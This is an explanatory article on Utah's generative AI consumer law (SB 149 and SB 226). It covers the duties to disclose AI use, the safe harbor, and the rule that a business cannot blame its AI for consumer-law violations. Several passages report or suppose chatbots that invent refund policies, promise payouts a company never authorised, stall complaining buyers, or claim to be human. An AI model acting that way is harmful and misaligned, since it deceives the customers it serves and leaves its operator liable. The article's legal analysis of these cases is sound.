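# Generative AI disclosure and liability rules in Kirk Cullimore's Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act

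## What the Act is and where its consumer rules stand in Utah law

The Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is the common name for a 2024 state law on businesses' duties to customers who deal with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A business had to disclose that it was using AI if a customer asked. Members of state-licensed occupations had to disclose this at the start, without being asked. A business that broke consumer law could not argue in its defense that the AI had made the statement or done the act. In 2025 the legislature repealed the section containing these rules and enacted a narrower version, now Title 13, Chapter 77 of the Utah Code.

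Kirk Cullimore, a Republican state senator, sponsored both bills, with Representative Jefferson Moss as House sponsor. The first, Senate Bill 149 (SB 149), took seven weeks from publication to signature. The bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) shows final votes of 26 to 0 in the Senate and 73 to 0 in the House, and nobody voted against the bill in committee. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May 2024. The consumer rules in the Utah Legislature's January 2024 draft of *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* have the same wording as those in the bill Cox signed.

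SB 149 also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state Department of Commerce. The office runs the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a program in which a company can test a product under an agreement with the state that may soften the penalties for breaking a rule.

Utah appears to have been the first state to write duties specifically about generative AI into its general consumer law. Guides to the law often make a broader claim. Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, for instance, credits Utah with the nation's first AI-focused consumer protection legislation. But California's bot law, in force since 2019, already barred people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone online into a purchase or a vote. Unlike California's rule, Utah's duty to answer a customer's question does not depend on an intent to deceive.

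### The consumer law underneath

The AI rules are short because they rely on older law. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection (the Division), part of the Department of Commerce, enforces a list of state consumer statutes. Since July 2026, the list in the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026) has contained 32 chapters, on subjects including pawnshops, fitness centers, online dating and emergency price controls. The most general is the Consumer Sales Practices Act (Title 13, Chapter 11), which forbids deceptive and unconscionable acts by sellers.

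Two terms from that act, "supplier" and "consumer transaction", now determine who must answer a customer's question about AI. Justia's *Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act* (2025) reproduces both definitions. The 2025 rewrite introduced these terms to the section, which in 2024 applied to any "person" who caused generative AI to interact with someone in connection with anything on the Division's list.

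A supplier is anyone who regularly solicits, engages in or enforces consumer transactions. Sellers and brokers qualify, and a debt collector would too, because of the word "enforces". A supplier need not deal directly with the consumer, so a retailer that hires another firm to run its chatbot is still a supplier. A person who uses an AI agent to sell one old sofa is not, because they don't sell regularly.

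A consumer transaction is a sale, lease or other transfer of goods, services or property to someone who wants it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The definition also covers certain business opportunities that require the buyer to put money and continuing work into a type of business that is new to them. It excludes securities and insurance, so the duty to answer doesn't apply to an insurer's sales chatbot, though other law may. Nor does the duty apply to a chatbot that sells software to companies for their own use. A charity's fundraising bot is covered because the definition expressly includes charitable solicitations.

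The definition covers offers, solicitations, completed sales and the performance of an agreement. A sales bot is therefore in scope even if the shopper buys nothing, and a support bot can be in scope even if the customer paid a year ago.

It is less certain whether the rules cover free chatbots. Chambers' *Utah's AI Governance Model* (2026), a commentary by the Utah law firm Kirton McConkie, argues that they may cover a free chatbot if it helps its owner earn money elsewhere, through data collection, sales leads or customer retention. The definition gives this some support because it includes transfers of services and doesn't mention price. A free assistant on a shop's website fits easily because it helps to solicit a sale. A free chatbot that stands alone and leads to no purchase is harder to fit in, because the conversation itself would have to count as a service transferred to the user,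 and the firm cites no ruling that it does.

### What counts as generative AI

None of the AI rules applies unless the system meets the statute's definition of generative AI. Under section 13-2-12, the section that the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) added to the code, a system had to meet three conditions:

- It came out of training on data.
- It interacted with a person through text, audio or visual communication.
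- It generated "non-scripted outputs" resembling what a human would create, with limited or no human oversight.

Cullimore's 2025 bill, SB 226, kept the first and third conditions and tightened the second. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), a system must be designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, not just interact with a person. An image generator that takes a typed request and returns a picture could meet the 2024 definition but is unlikely to meet the 2025 one, because it does not converse with the user.

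SB 226 also changed the opening words from "artificial system" in the 2024 text to "artificial intelligence technology system". The current text uses the definition of "artificial intelligence technology" from the chapter on the AI office, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). That definition covers any computer product with a part that predicts, recommends or decides things in a way that affects the physical world or a virtual one. Because it is so broad, the main limits on which systems qualify come from the three conditions.

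The statute applies its definition to no examples, so answers for particular products have to come from the wording.

A phone menu that plays recordings and asks the caller to press one for billing does not meet either version of the definition, because no part of it was trained and everything it plays is scripted. A menu that recognizes the spoken word "billing" does use a trained model, but it still falls outside both versions because it replies with recordings.

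Most automated appointment reminders also fall outside the definition of generative AI, because the software only inserts a name and a time into a template. If a dental office instead has a language model write each reminder, the system was arguably generative AI under the 2024 wording, provided that a one-way text message counts as interacting with the patient. It almost certainly is not under the 2025 wording, because a notice is not a conversation. If the patient can text back to ask for a different day and the model answers, the system meets both definitions.

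A customer-support chatbot built on a large language model clearly falls inside both. Older support bots that walk the customer through a decision tree fall outside both, however chatty their canned replies. Bots in which a trained model picks the best of several hundred prewritten answers are harder to classify. Each answer is scripted, which suggests that these bots fall outside, but the model's choice among the answers is not. The statute does not define "non-scripted", and a cautious business would not want to be the test case.

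The last case is an AI draft that an employee checks before sending. The third condition requires limited or no human oversight, and an employee who reads every message and can rewrite it provides much more than that, so both versions should exclude the draft. The draft may also fall outside the 2025 wording because a drafting tool that only staff see may not simulate conversation with a consumer. However, the statute doesn't define "limited". An employee who approves 200 drafts an hour is hardly overseeing them, and the Division could reasonably argue that those customers are talking to the AI.

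### From section 13-2-12 to Chapter 77

SB 149 put all the consumer rules in section 13-2-12, within the chapter that establishes the Division. It put the office and the testing program in a separate chapter, numbered 70 in the bill. In the code, that chapter is Chapter 72, and Chapter 70 is another 2024 law, on automatic renewal contracts.

SB 226 then repealed section 13-2-12 and replaced it with a chapter of six sections. BillTrack50 (2025) dates the governor's signature to 27 March 2025, and both the repeal and the new chapter took effect on 7 May 2025. The numbering again differs between the bill and the code. SB 226 called the new chapter 75, but it is Chapter 77 in the published code, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 13-75-103 in the bill is therefore section 13-77-103 in the code.

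The 2026 session changed only the cross-references in Chapter 77. Senator Todd Weiler's SB 38, a long clean-up of consumer statutes, became law on 17 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and took effect on 6 May. It renumbered section 13-2-1, which holds the Division's list of statutes, as section 13-2-102, and updated Chapter 77 to match. It also corrected SB 226's reference to the AI office from section 13-74-201 to section 13-72-201.

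SB 38's more substantive change was to add Chapter 77 to the list of statutes that the Division's own chapter directs it to enforce. For its first year, Chapter 77 had directed the Division to enforce it but was missing from that list. SB 38 left the duties and the definition of generative AI as they were in SB 226.

### The expiry dates

Writers often say that Utah's AI disclosure rules were due to expire in 2025 and that lawmakers extended them to 2027. A February 2026 update to BABL AI's *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (2024) treats all of SB 149 as expiring on 1 July 2027. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists two 2025 bills as narrowing the disclosure rules, but one of them, SB 332, only moves a repeal date.

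The repeal clauses do not support this. SB 149 scheduled "Title 13, Chapter 70", the chapter on the office and the testing program, for repeal on 1 May 2025. Section 13-2-12, which contained the disclosure duties, was in Chapter 2, and the bill set no end date for it. If the legislature had done nothing in 2025, the office would have ended and the disclosure duties would have continued in their original, broader form. Those duties ended that May because SB 226 repealed them.

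The 2025 extension followed the same pattern. SB 226 moved the repeal date of Chapter 72 to 1 July 2027. SB 332, another Cullimore bill, made the same change, and its text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), contains nothing else of substance. Both bills would ordinarily have taken effect on 7 May, six days after the chapter was due to lapse. That is probably why each allowed the new repeal date to take effect on the governor's approval if two-thirds of the members of each house voted for the bill. AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the date of enactment as 25 March 2025, before the 1 May lapse date. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), which lists end dates for Title 13, names Chapter 72 but not Chapter 77.

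In the Utah Code, the title "Artificial Intelligence Policy Act" belongs only to Chapter 72. People use it for everything in SB 149, and the wording of the bill's own summary encourages this. The Act's 2027 expiration date applies to the office but not to the disclosure rules.

The 2026 session did not give the consumer rules an end date either. It did amend Chapter 72 through House Bill 320, which Cullimore sponsored in the Senate. *Gov. Cox signs 72 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (Utah Governor's Office, 2026) lists the bill among those signed on 18 March. The opening summary of *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) lists new definitions and changes to the office's duties and agreements, but no new repeal date. The legislature's electronic file of the bill still marks amended sections of Chapter 72 as ending on 1 July 2027. The office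 and its testing program will end on that day unless the legislature acts first.

Chapter 77 would survive a lapse of Chapter 72, but its definition of generative AI would open with a term that was no longer defined, "artificial intelligence technology." A court could treat the old meaning as fixed when Chapter 77 adopted it, or it could give the term its ordinary sense. The choice would probably matter little, because Chapter 77 spells out the three conditions a system must meet, and a system that meets them is artificial intelligence in any ordinary sense. The meanings of "supplier" and "consumer transaction" come from the Consumer Sales Practices Act, which a lapse of Chapter 72 would not affect.

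The other gap could cause more practical trouble. Chapter 77 lets the Division make rules on which forms of AI disclosure protect a business from enforcement, but only "in consultation with the office". If the office no longer existed, a business that opposed a new rule could argue that the Division had skipped a required step. The legislature could close both gaps with a line or two, much as it corrected the reference to the office in 2026.

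## The duty to disclose: when a consumer asks, and at the start in licensed occupations

SB 226 kept but narrowed both of SB 149's disclosure duties: the duty of businesses to disclose when a customer asks, and the duty of people in state-licensed occupations to disclose up front.

### When a consumer asks

The Utah Legislature's 2024 text required a business to disclose clearly and conspicuously, "if asked or prompted", that the other party was interacting with generative AI and not a human. *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Legislature's slides for a Senate committee, illustrated the duty with a text message from the retailer REI that offers financing. The recipient can't tell whether a person or an AI sent the message, but if they ask, the AI has to answer honestly.

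SB 226 limited the duty to suppliers in consumer transactions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this excluded dealings between businesses and dealings with employees, which the earlier version had covered. The customer must still ask or otherwise prompt the supplier about whether it is using AI, but the bill also requires the question to be a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are interacting with a human or with AI.

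As in 2024, the supplier must answer that the consumer is dealing with generative AI and not a human. "I'm part of the support team" would fail under both versions. The requirement for how plainly the supplier must say this has changed. The Utah Legislature's draft of 11 February 2025 still required a clear and conspicuous answer, but those words are missing from the draft of 14 February, which LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226 Compare Versions* (2025) compares with the final bill. The law firm McDermott's *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* (2024) relied on those words when it warned that a notice in the terms and conditions probably would not be enough. That advice probably still holds, because the supplier has to disclose to the individual who asks, and a page of terms is a poor way to answer a question. But a supplier now has more room to bury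 the answer in a long message.

The statutory wording is "prompts the supplier", but customers will usually put the question to the chatbot. A supplier could try to argue that asking its chatbot is not the same as asking the company. Under that reading the duty would almost never apply, because the chatbot is usually the company's only representative in the conversation. In practice, the supplier has to make sure that the model gives a true answer, which takes some care if the supplier has also told it to play a human employee.

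How clear does a question have to be? The statute gives no examples, so three common situations have to be tested against the wording.

"Are you real?" would have triggered the 2024 duty in almost any chat, because it prompts the business to say whether the customer is talking to a human. Under the 2025 wording, the context matters. If a customer types it to Emma in a support chat, it almost certainly means "are you human?" If someone sends it in reply to an unexpected text about a delivery fee, it could equally mean "is this a scam?", and the supplier could argue that the request was ambiguous. "Are you a real person?" removes the doubt. A sensible supplier will answer both questions in the same way, since the answer takes only one sentence.

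A customer who asks "Can I speak to someone?" is requesting a human, not asking whether they are already talking to one. Under the 2024 wording, the customer could have argued that this request "prompted" a disclosure, because people rarely ask for a person unless they suspect they are talking to a bot. That argument fails under the 2025 wording. Neither version requires the business to transfer the customer to a human. If the bot replies "You're speaking to someone now", the supplier has probably still not broken the disclosure duty, but the reply is misleading and could breach the Consumer Sales Practices Act's general ban on deceptive acts.

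A consumer who never asks gets no on-request disclosure under either version, even if the bot has a human name and a photograph. The rule's main weakness is that someone fully convinced that the bot is human has no reason to ask, so the duty mostly helps people who are already suspicious.

### Who has to disclose at the start

The up-front duty applies in a "regulated occupation", one that the Department of Commerce regulates and that requires a license or state certification. The department's Division of Professional Licensing administers all the licensing laws in Title 58 of the Utah Code. A State of Utah list of professions includes architecture, chiropractic, contracting, cosmetology, dentistry, electrical work and deception detection.

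The definition's reference to state certification adds little. People need a license before they can do licensed work for pay, but a state certification only lets them use the title "state certified." Anyone can do the same work without the title, so it's hard to see how an occupation that offers only certification could meet a definition that requires it to practice.

In a regulated occupation, the disclosure must be prominent. The statute doesn't define "prominently", but a prominent notice is ordinarily one that a client will see or hear without looking for it. A sentence at the top of the chat window should be enough, but a line in the website's footer probably isn't. The notice doesn't have to name the model or explain how it works.

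The disclosure must come aloud at the start of a spoken exchange, and in writing before a written exchange starts. The 2024 text required the written notice to go out "through electronic messaging", but the Utah Legislature's current text allows any form of writing, so a notice on the page that opens the chat should count. If the only notice is a chatbot's first message, such as "Hi, I'm an AI assistant", it may come too late because the written exchange has arguably already begun.

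McDermott also asked in 2024 whether one disclosure per patient was enough or whether each use needed its own. Both versions tie the disclosure to the start of an exchange, which favors repeating it in each new conversation. A three-week text thread has no obvious new start after the first day, so the wording doesn't settle whether a new question on day ten needs another disclosure.

### The limit to high-risk interactions

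In 2024 the up-front duty covered any interaction with generative AI "in the provision of regulated services". SB 226 kept that phrase and added a condition: the use of AI must also amount to a high-risk AI interaction. The statute lists two kinds, and the Division may add others by rule:

- The interaction involves collecting sensitive personal information, which includes health, financial and biometric data.
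- The interaction involves giving personalized recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on to make a significant personal decision. Financial, legal, medical and mental health advice or services are the listed examples.

Either is enough, because the word "or" joins the items. Gluck and Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) both mistakenly use "and", as if an interaction had to involve sensitive data and personalized advice together. A business that followed them could wrongly conclude that an AI that records a patient's symptoms but gives no advice needs no disclosure.

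On 25 February 2025 Cullimore proposed an amendment that would have weakened the reliance test by covering only advice that "is intended to be relied upon". A business could have avoided that test with a disclaimer that its chatbot was for information only. The Utah Legislature did not include the amendment in the final law. The enacted test is whether a client could reasonably rely on the advice, so a disclaimer helps the business only if it makes such reliance unreasonable.

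A therapist who uses a chatbot for client intake may have to disclose that it is AI, because counseling is a regulated occupation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical Mental Health Counseling* page covers license applications and supervision. A chatbot that asks new clients about their symptoms, medication and past treatment collects health data, so the interaction is high-risk even if the bot gives no advice. It is less clear whether intake counts as therapy. The duty applies when "an individual receiving services" interacts with AI in the provision of regulated services, and someone who has not yet had an appointment may not be receiving any. The committee slides from 2024 used a very similar case, in which a licensed mental health company's AI tool engages potential clients at a public school, and concluded that the company must disclose. The 2025 wording supports that conclusion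 less well because it added the words "receiving services". If the bot only takes a name and insurance details, the therapist has a fair argument that treatment has not begun. If it asks about suicidal thoughts and sorts clients by urgency, it is doing part of a therapist's assessment, and the therapist should disclose.

Contractors need a license, but a contractor whose bot only takes an address and offers appointment times owes no up-front disclosure, because the bot collects no sensitive information and gives no advice on significant decisions. A homeowner who asks must still get a true answer, because home repair is a consumer transaction. Small additions to the bot could trigger the up-front duty. If it takes a financing application, it collects financial data, although the contractor could argue that arranging credit is not contracting work. If it analyzes photographs of a cracked foundation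 and tells the owner that the house needs a $40,000 repair, it gives personalized information that the owner could well rely on for a significant decision. Construction is not among the statute's listed examples, but the list begins with "including" and so isn't complete.

A lawyer's chatbot that advises tenants on how to fight an eviction is plainly high-risk, but lawyers appear to fall outside the up-front duty because the Department of Commerce does not license them. Utah's constitution instead gives the state Supreme Court control over admission to the practice of law. A committee of the court is now tasked with recommending which legal technology the state should regulate as the practice of law (Utah Supreme Court, 2026).

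The stronger reading of the statute excludes lawyers, because the definition of a regulated occupation expressly requires regulation by the Department of Commerce. However, Bloomberg Law's *Utah’s Regulation of Lawyers’ AI Use* (2025) treats attorneys as covered, and Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* gives them as an example of a regulated occupation. The best support for their view is that the definition of a high-risk interaction includes "legal advice or services", which would have little effect if no lawyer were covered. But that definition describes the interaction, not the occupation. Even if lawyers are excluded, a law firm that sells to consumers probably owes the on-request disclosure as a supplier.

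### From "person" to "individual"

The 2024 duty fell on "a person who provides the services of a regulated occupation", and in Utah's code "person" normally includes companies. The 2025 duty falls on "an individual providing services in a regulated occupation", which ordinarily means a human being.

In a clinic that employs therapists, each therapist therefore owes the disclosure, even if the clinic chose the chatbot and wrote its instructions. If a company offers a fully automated service with no licensed human providing it, there may be no individual who owes the up-front disclosure, even though this is when a client would most want to know. Such a company may be breaking the licensing laws, and a disclosure would not cure that.

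The legislature may not have meant to release companies from the up-front disclosure. SB 226 replaced "person" with "individual" in several places, including the definition of a license and the description of the customer, which looks more like tidying than a change in policy. The Division could also argue that a clinic acts through its licensed staff and is responsible for their omissions. However, McDermott thought that companies were only partly covered even under the old wording. In its example, a company whose AI tool helped patients decide what care they needed had to disclose only on request, while a physician who used similar AI with a patient had to disclose at the outset. Under the plain wording of the 2025 text, a company running a chatbot does not owe the up-front disclosure in its own right, but it still owes the on-request disclosure if it is a supplier.

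Utah's separate 2025 law on mental health chatbots (Utah Legislature, *Disclosure requirements*, 2025) requires the supplier to disclose before the user first gets access, at the start of any interaction after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. This duty applies even if no licensed therapist is involved, but the law does not cover a tool that only connects people to a human therapist.

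### Why Cullimore narrowed his own law

Cullimore explained the change to the Senate Business and Labor Committee on 14 February 2025, nine months after SB 149 took effect. *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses*, Sollitt's report on the hearing for The Salt Lake Tribune, quoted him as calling the first law "a little broad". He considered it too "onerous" for small businesses that don't handle sensitive information, such as salons and barber shops. For financial, legal, medical and mental health services, he said, "the consumer should know upfront that they're dealing with AI".

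Sollitt reported no opposing testimony. The committee voted 5 to 0, with three members not voting (Utah State Senate, 2025). A House committee backed the bill 7 to 0 on 4 March, also with three members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2025).

Salons were an apt example because cosmetology is on the state's list of professions. Under the 2024 text, a salon whose AI answered the phone had reason to worry that it had to disclose the AI on every call. It could have argued that booking a haircut is not providing cosmetology services, but it risked a fine of up to $2,500 per violation if that was wrong. The disclosure takes about five seconds, so the legal risk was a greater burden than the work. Cullimore's complaint also fits what legislators heard in 2024. The committee slides described the mandatory disclosure as "limited" and meant for "sensitive interactions", but the text of SB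 149 contained no such limit.

SB 226 mostly resolves the complaint, because a bot that only books haircuts no longer triggers the up-front duty to disclose. But collecting health data is enough on its own, so a salon bot that asks about scalp conditions or allergies before a hair-dye appointment may be conducting a high-risk AI interaction, at least if the questions count as part of the cosmetologist's service.

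The bill also requires less up-front notice than Cullimore described to the committee. Consumers get it only when an individual in an occupation licensed by the Department of Commerce is providing the service, not whenever AI gives financial, legal or medical advice. The duty doesn't cover a bank's chatbot that recommends a loan or, on the better reading, a law firm's chatbot.

Consumers lost little in the low-risk cases. Few people are worse off for not knowing that software booked their haircut, and they can still ask. The tighter trigger for the on-request duty is a larger loss, since it favors people who know how to phrase the question. The change from "person" to "individual" could be the largest loss, and Cullimore's reported argument didn't require it. He was concerned about businesses that handle nothing sensitive, but that change matters most for companies that offer health or financial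 services through AI.

### The safe harbor

SB 226 also gave businesses a way to avoid these uncertainties. A person is not subject to an enforcement action for violating the disclosure section if their AI does the following:

1. It makes the disclosure itself. The condition is that the "generative artificial intelligence" discloses, so a sign in the lobby or a clause in the terms of service probably doesn't count.
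2. It does so clearly and conspicuously.
3. It discloses at the outset of any interaction connected with a consumer transaction or regulated services, and also throughout the interaction.
4. It conveys any one of three things: that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant.

The statute joins "at the outset" and "throughout" with "and", so a disclosure in the greeting alone is not enough. Gluck's summary presents the two as alternatives. In a text chat, a permanent label such as "AI assistant" beside each message should satisfy both requirements. Complying on phone calls is harder because a spoken disclosure lasts only a moment and the statute doesn't specify how often the AI must repeat it.

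A shop with an ordinary support bot must do more to qualify for the safe harbor than to meet the duty, which only requires it to answer when asked. But a shop that qualifies no longer has to work out whether "Are you real?" was a clear request, and a licensed professional who qualifies doesn't have to decide whether an intake form is high-risk. The safe harbor also helps with the awkward timing rule for written exchanges, because a disclosure "at the outset" can be the bot's first message. It therefore encourages businesses to voluntarily give the kind of up-front notice that Cullimore had called onerous for salons.

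The protection covers only the disclosure section. If a properly labeled bot misstates a refund policy, the label does not reduce the business's liability for the misstatement. Chapter 77 also leaves every other remedy under state and federal law in place, so a licensing board can still discipline a therapist whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the mental health chatbot law still applies in full.

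The disclosure section also requires licensed individuals to meet all the requirements of their occupation when they work through AI. Because the bill puts this rule in that section, the safe harbor, read literally, has the odd effect of protecting a professional whose bot is clearly labeled as AI from a Chapter 77 action for breaking the rule, though not from an action under the licensing laws themselves.

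A business could also lose the protection partway through a conversation. Suppose a chat window is labeled "AI assistant", and a customer asks whether they are talking to a person. The label probably still protects the business if the bot ignores the question, but if it answers "Yes, I'm a person", the Division would have a strong argument that the AI did not clearly disclose what it was throughout the interaction.

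## Why a business cannot blame the AI for breaking consumer law

Even a business with a clearly labeled chatbot is responsible if the chatbot deceives a customer. The no-defense rule stops the business from blaming the AI. SB 226 kept the three limbs of the 2024 rule word for word. In the Utah Legislature's current text, it is not a defense that generative AI:

- "made the violative statement". For example, a shop's chatbot tells a buyer that a refurbished laptop is new.
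- "undertook the violative act". A sales bot adds a $15 monthly service plan to an order and charges the customer's card, although the customer never agreed to it.
- "was used in furtherance of the violation". A seller takes payment for a sofa, doesn't ship it in the promised time, and uses a chatbot to stall buyers who complain. The seller commits the violation and the AI helps.

The Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2026), part of the Consumer Sales Practices Act, lists the conduct in all three examples as deceptive.

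The rule creates no new offense. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection must still prove that the business violated a statute the Division enforces. Its published list includes the Consumer Sales Practices Act and laws on telephone fraud, charitable solicitations, automatic renewals, business opportunities, debt management, ticket sales, home solar sales, consumer privacy and mental health chatbots. Chapter 77 is also on the list, so a supplier whose bot denies being AI can't blame the bot.

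The rule doesn't depend on who brings the case, so both the Division and a consumer who sues under the Consumer Sales Practices Act should be able to rely on it. But it doesn't apply to claims for breach of contract or negligence, because those claims don't rest on a statute that the Division enforces.

The rule has never made liability depend on whether a business disclosed its use of AI. The Utah Legislature's summary at the top of SB 149 misleadingly described the bill as establishing liability for AI that violates consumer law "if not properly disclosed", which implies that a business could avoid liability by disclosing.

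### The chatbot that invents a refund

Suppose a store sells headphones with no right of return. A shopper asks the store's chatbot whether she can return them if she doesn't like them, and it answers that she has 60 days to do so for a full refund. She pays $180 and brings them back on day 40, but the store refuses to refund her.

The deceptive act is the chatbot's answer, not the store's refusal to give the customer a refund. A supplier commits a deceptive act if it falsely indicates that a consumer transaction involves "rights, remedies, or obligations." The store could argue that the answer was true because the chatbot's promise was binding, but then it would owe the customer the refund.

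The store would naturally argue that it never offered refunds, since the model made up the policy, no employee wrote or approved it, and the real policy was on the website. The no-defense rule bars the argument about the model. It doesn't bar the argument about the website, which has nothing to do with AI, but that argument is weak. In *Martinez v. Best Buy Co.* (2012), Judge James Davis wrote for the Utah Court of Appeals that customers who could have read the true terms might still recover if the business had knowingly deceived them.

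The store can also dispute the facts by producing a transcript which shows that the chatbot gave the correct policy, or that the shopper told the chatbot to repeat the words "you get a full refund" and so was not deceived by them.

If the store tested and monitored its chatbot, it may also be able to reduce what it pays. The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) limits what a consumer who sues can recover if the supplier shows that the violation was a "bona fide error" that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The consumer can then recover only the amount by which the violation unjustly enriched the supplier, which might be less than the full $180. The no-defense rule probably doesn't remove this limit, because the limit reduces the payment without excusing the violation.

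Something similar happened to Robert Brown, a Choice Home Warranty customer whose air conditioner had failed. According to *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL, Brown asked in the company's chat window for the maximum payout of $3,000 and received a reply agreeing to it. He was then assured several times that the payment was on its way. When it didn't arrive, he called the company, and a representative told him that the AI had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating" with a lot of people. The company paid after KSL contacted it.

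Katie Hass, the Division's director, said in KSL's 2025 follow-up, *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*, that "'The chatbot did it,' is not going to be an excuse" for deceptive practices. She invited consumers to file a report if a company won't honor its bot's promise. KSL presented the no-defense rule as part of the 2025 changes, but it had been law since May 2024. A company in Choice's position might instead argue that a home warranty is a form of insurance and so not a consumer transaction.

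### Whether a company knows what its chatbot said

In the rule's first year, the headphone store would have had a better argument, which is that it didn't know what its chatbot had said. At that time, a supplier committed one of the listed deceptive acts only if it acted "knowingly or intentionally".

Utah courts have disagreed about what those words required. In the Best Buy case, an employee wrongly told a couple they needed to sign a credit card application in two places, and one signature enrolled them in a paid protection service. The couple lost because they had no evidence that the misstatement was knowing or intentional. Davis also cited a 2001 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court described the act as requiring a supplier to "knowingly or intentionally deceive the consumer". On that reading, a store would almost never be liable for a refund policy its chatbot invented, because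 nobody at the store meant to deceive anyone.

In January 2026 the Court of Appeals read the same words more generously to consumers. Richard Tidwell had paid $11,000 for a used Toyota pickup after a dealer's agent told him that the frame was fine. A safety inspector later found the frame so rusted that the truck was unsafe to drive. The trial judge dismissed Tidwell's claim under the act because he hadn't shown that the sellers knew about the rust. Judge John Luthy (2026), writing for the court in *Tidwell v. Jensen*, reversed that ruling. He reasoned that the sellers had to make the statement knowingly but didn't have to know it was false, because "knowingly" described how the supplier made the statement and the rest of the clause described the truck's actual condition.

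That reading only partly solves the chatbot problem. A salesman who says a frame is fine knows he is saying it, but when a chatbot composes a new sentence, nobody at the store knows the sentence exists. The Division could reply that the store knew enough because it knowingly set up the chatbot to answer questions about returns. The store would answer that knowing a chatbot will discuss returns is different from knowing it will promise 60 days.

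The no-defense rule probably didn't settle this. A defense excuses a business after the other side has proved its case, whereas knowledge was part of what the other side had to prove. A store that said "you haven't shown that we knew" wasn't, strictly, offering the AI as a defense. Eden reads the rule more broadly in *The New Frontier of Consumer Protection Law*, a law firm's guide to SB 149, saying that Utah treats a violation by generative AI as if the company had committed it. The Division could support that reading by arguing that the rule would otherwise have had very little effect on the most common kinds of deception. But the statute only takes away a defense, and SB 149 itself kept "knowingly or intentionally" when it reprinted the list of deceptive acts.

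A company also has a harder time claiming ignorance once it knows that its AI is misleading customers. Choice's representative knew this about its AI, so the company would have struggled to say it was unaware of any false promises it let the AI make after that.

The legislature removed most of the problem in 2025 through a bill unrelated to AI. Senator Evan Vickers's SB 42 deleted "knowingly or intentionally" from the list of deceptive acts, effective 7 May 2025, the same day Chapter 77 took effect. The change brought the act closer to its original form, which had no intent requirement. Legislators had added "with intent to deceive" in 1985 and replaced it with "knowingly or intentionally" in 1995.

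For conversations since that date, the Division only has to show that the store indicated a refund right that didn't exist. The store can still argue that the chatbot made the claim, but the no-defense rule bars that argument. The rule is therefore much more useful alongside SB 42 than it was in its first year.

The old wording still matters for conversations that took place before it changed. In Tidwell's case, the court applied the version in force when he bought the truck in 2017. The Utah Legislature's 2025 text gave the Division five years to sue in court and ten to bring an administrative action.

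Intent also remains part of the test for some charity fundraising. If a fundraising bot falsely says that a gift will go to a particular charity, the Division doesn't have to prove intent. But if the bot falsely says that the gift will pay for a particular purpose, such as flood relief, the Division must still prove "intent to deceive". A charity whose chatbot invented the flood relief program could say that it didn't intend to deceive anyone, which would raise the same difficulty for the no-defense rule as in 2024.

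### Advertising that an AI wrote

Since 2025, the no-defense rule has covered only systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. A program that produces product descriptions or banner ads doesn't do that, so the rule probably doesn't apply if the program writes "half off our usual price" for an item the store has never sold for more.

The result may differ if the store's marketing employee gets the same line from ChatGPT. The definition concerns what a system is designed to do, and ChatGPT is designed to converse with the public, even if this user was at work. But if the employee checked the ad before publishing it, the definition might not apply because of that human oversight. It makes little sense for the rule to depend on which program the store used, since the shopper sees the same ad.

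An ad can violate the Consumer Sales Practices Act on its own, and the Act lists falsely indicating a price advantage as a deceptive act. A store that publishes an AI-written ad makes the claims in it, just as it would if an advertising agency had written the copy. Since SB 42, it doesn't help the store that nobody checked whether the claims were true.

Chapter 77 preserves other remedies and creates no defense for AI that falls outside the narrowed definition. The text therefore gives little support to a store that argues the legislature narrowed the definition to let businesses blame other kinds of AI.

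### Whether the rule adds anything

If ordinary law already covers the advertisement, it may also cover the chatbot. Businesses have long been responsible for their websites and staff, and courts seem to have little reason to treat a chatbot differently. On this view, the no-defense rule only restates existing law.

The best-known chatbot case supports the objection. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. This was not the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found in February 2024 that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate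 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

Rivers did not need an AI statute to reach that result. Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools.

But Air Canada did try to avoid responsibility. In a passage that Low (2024) singled out, Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. A month later, Governor Cox signed SB 149, which ruled out much the same argument.

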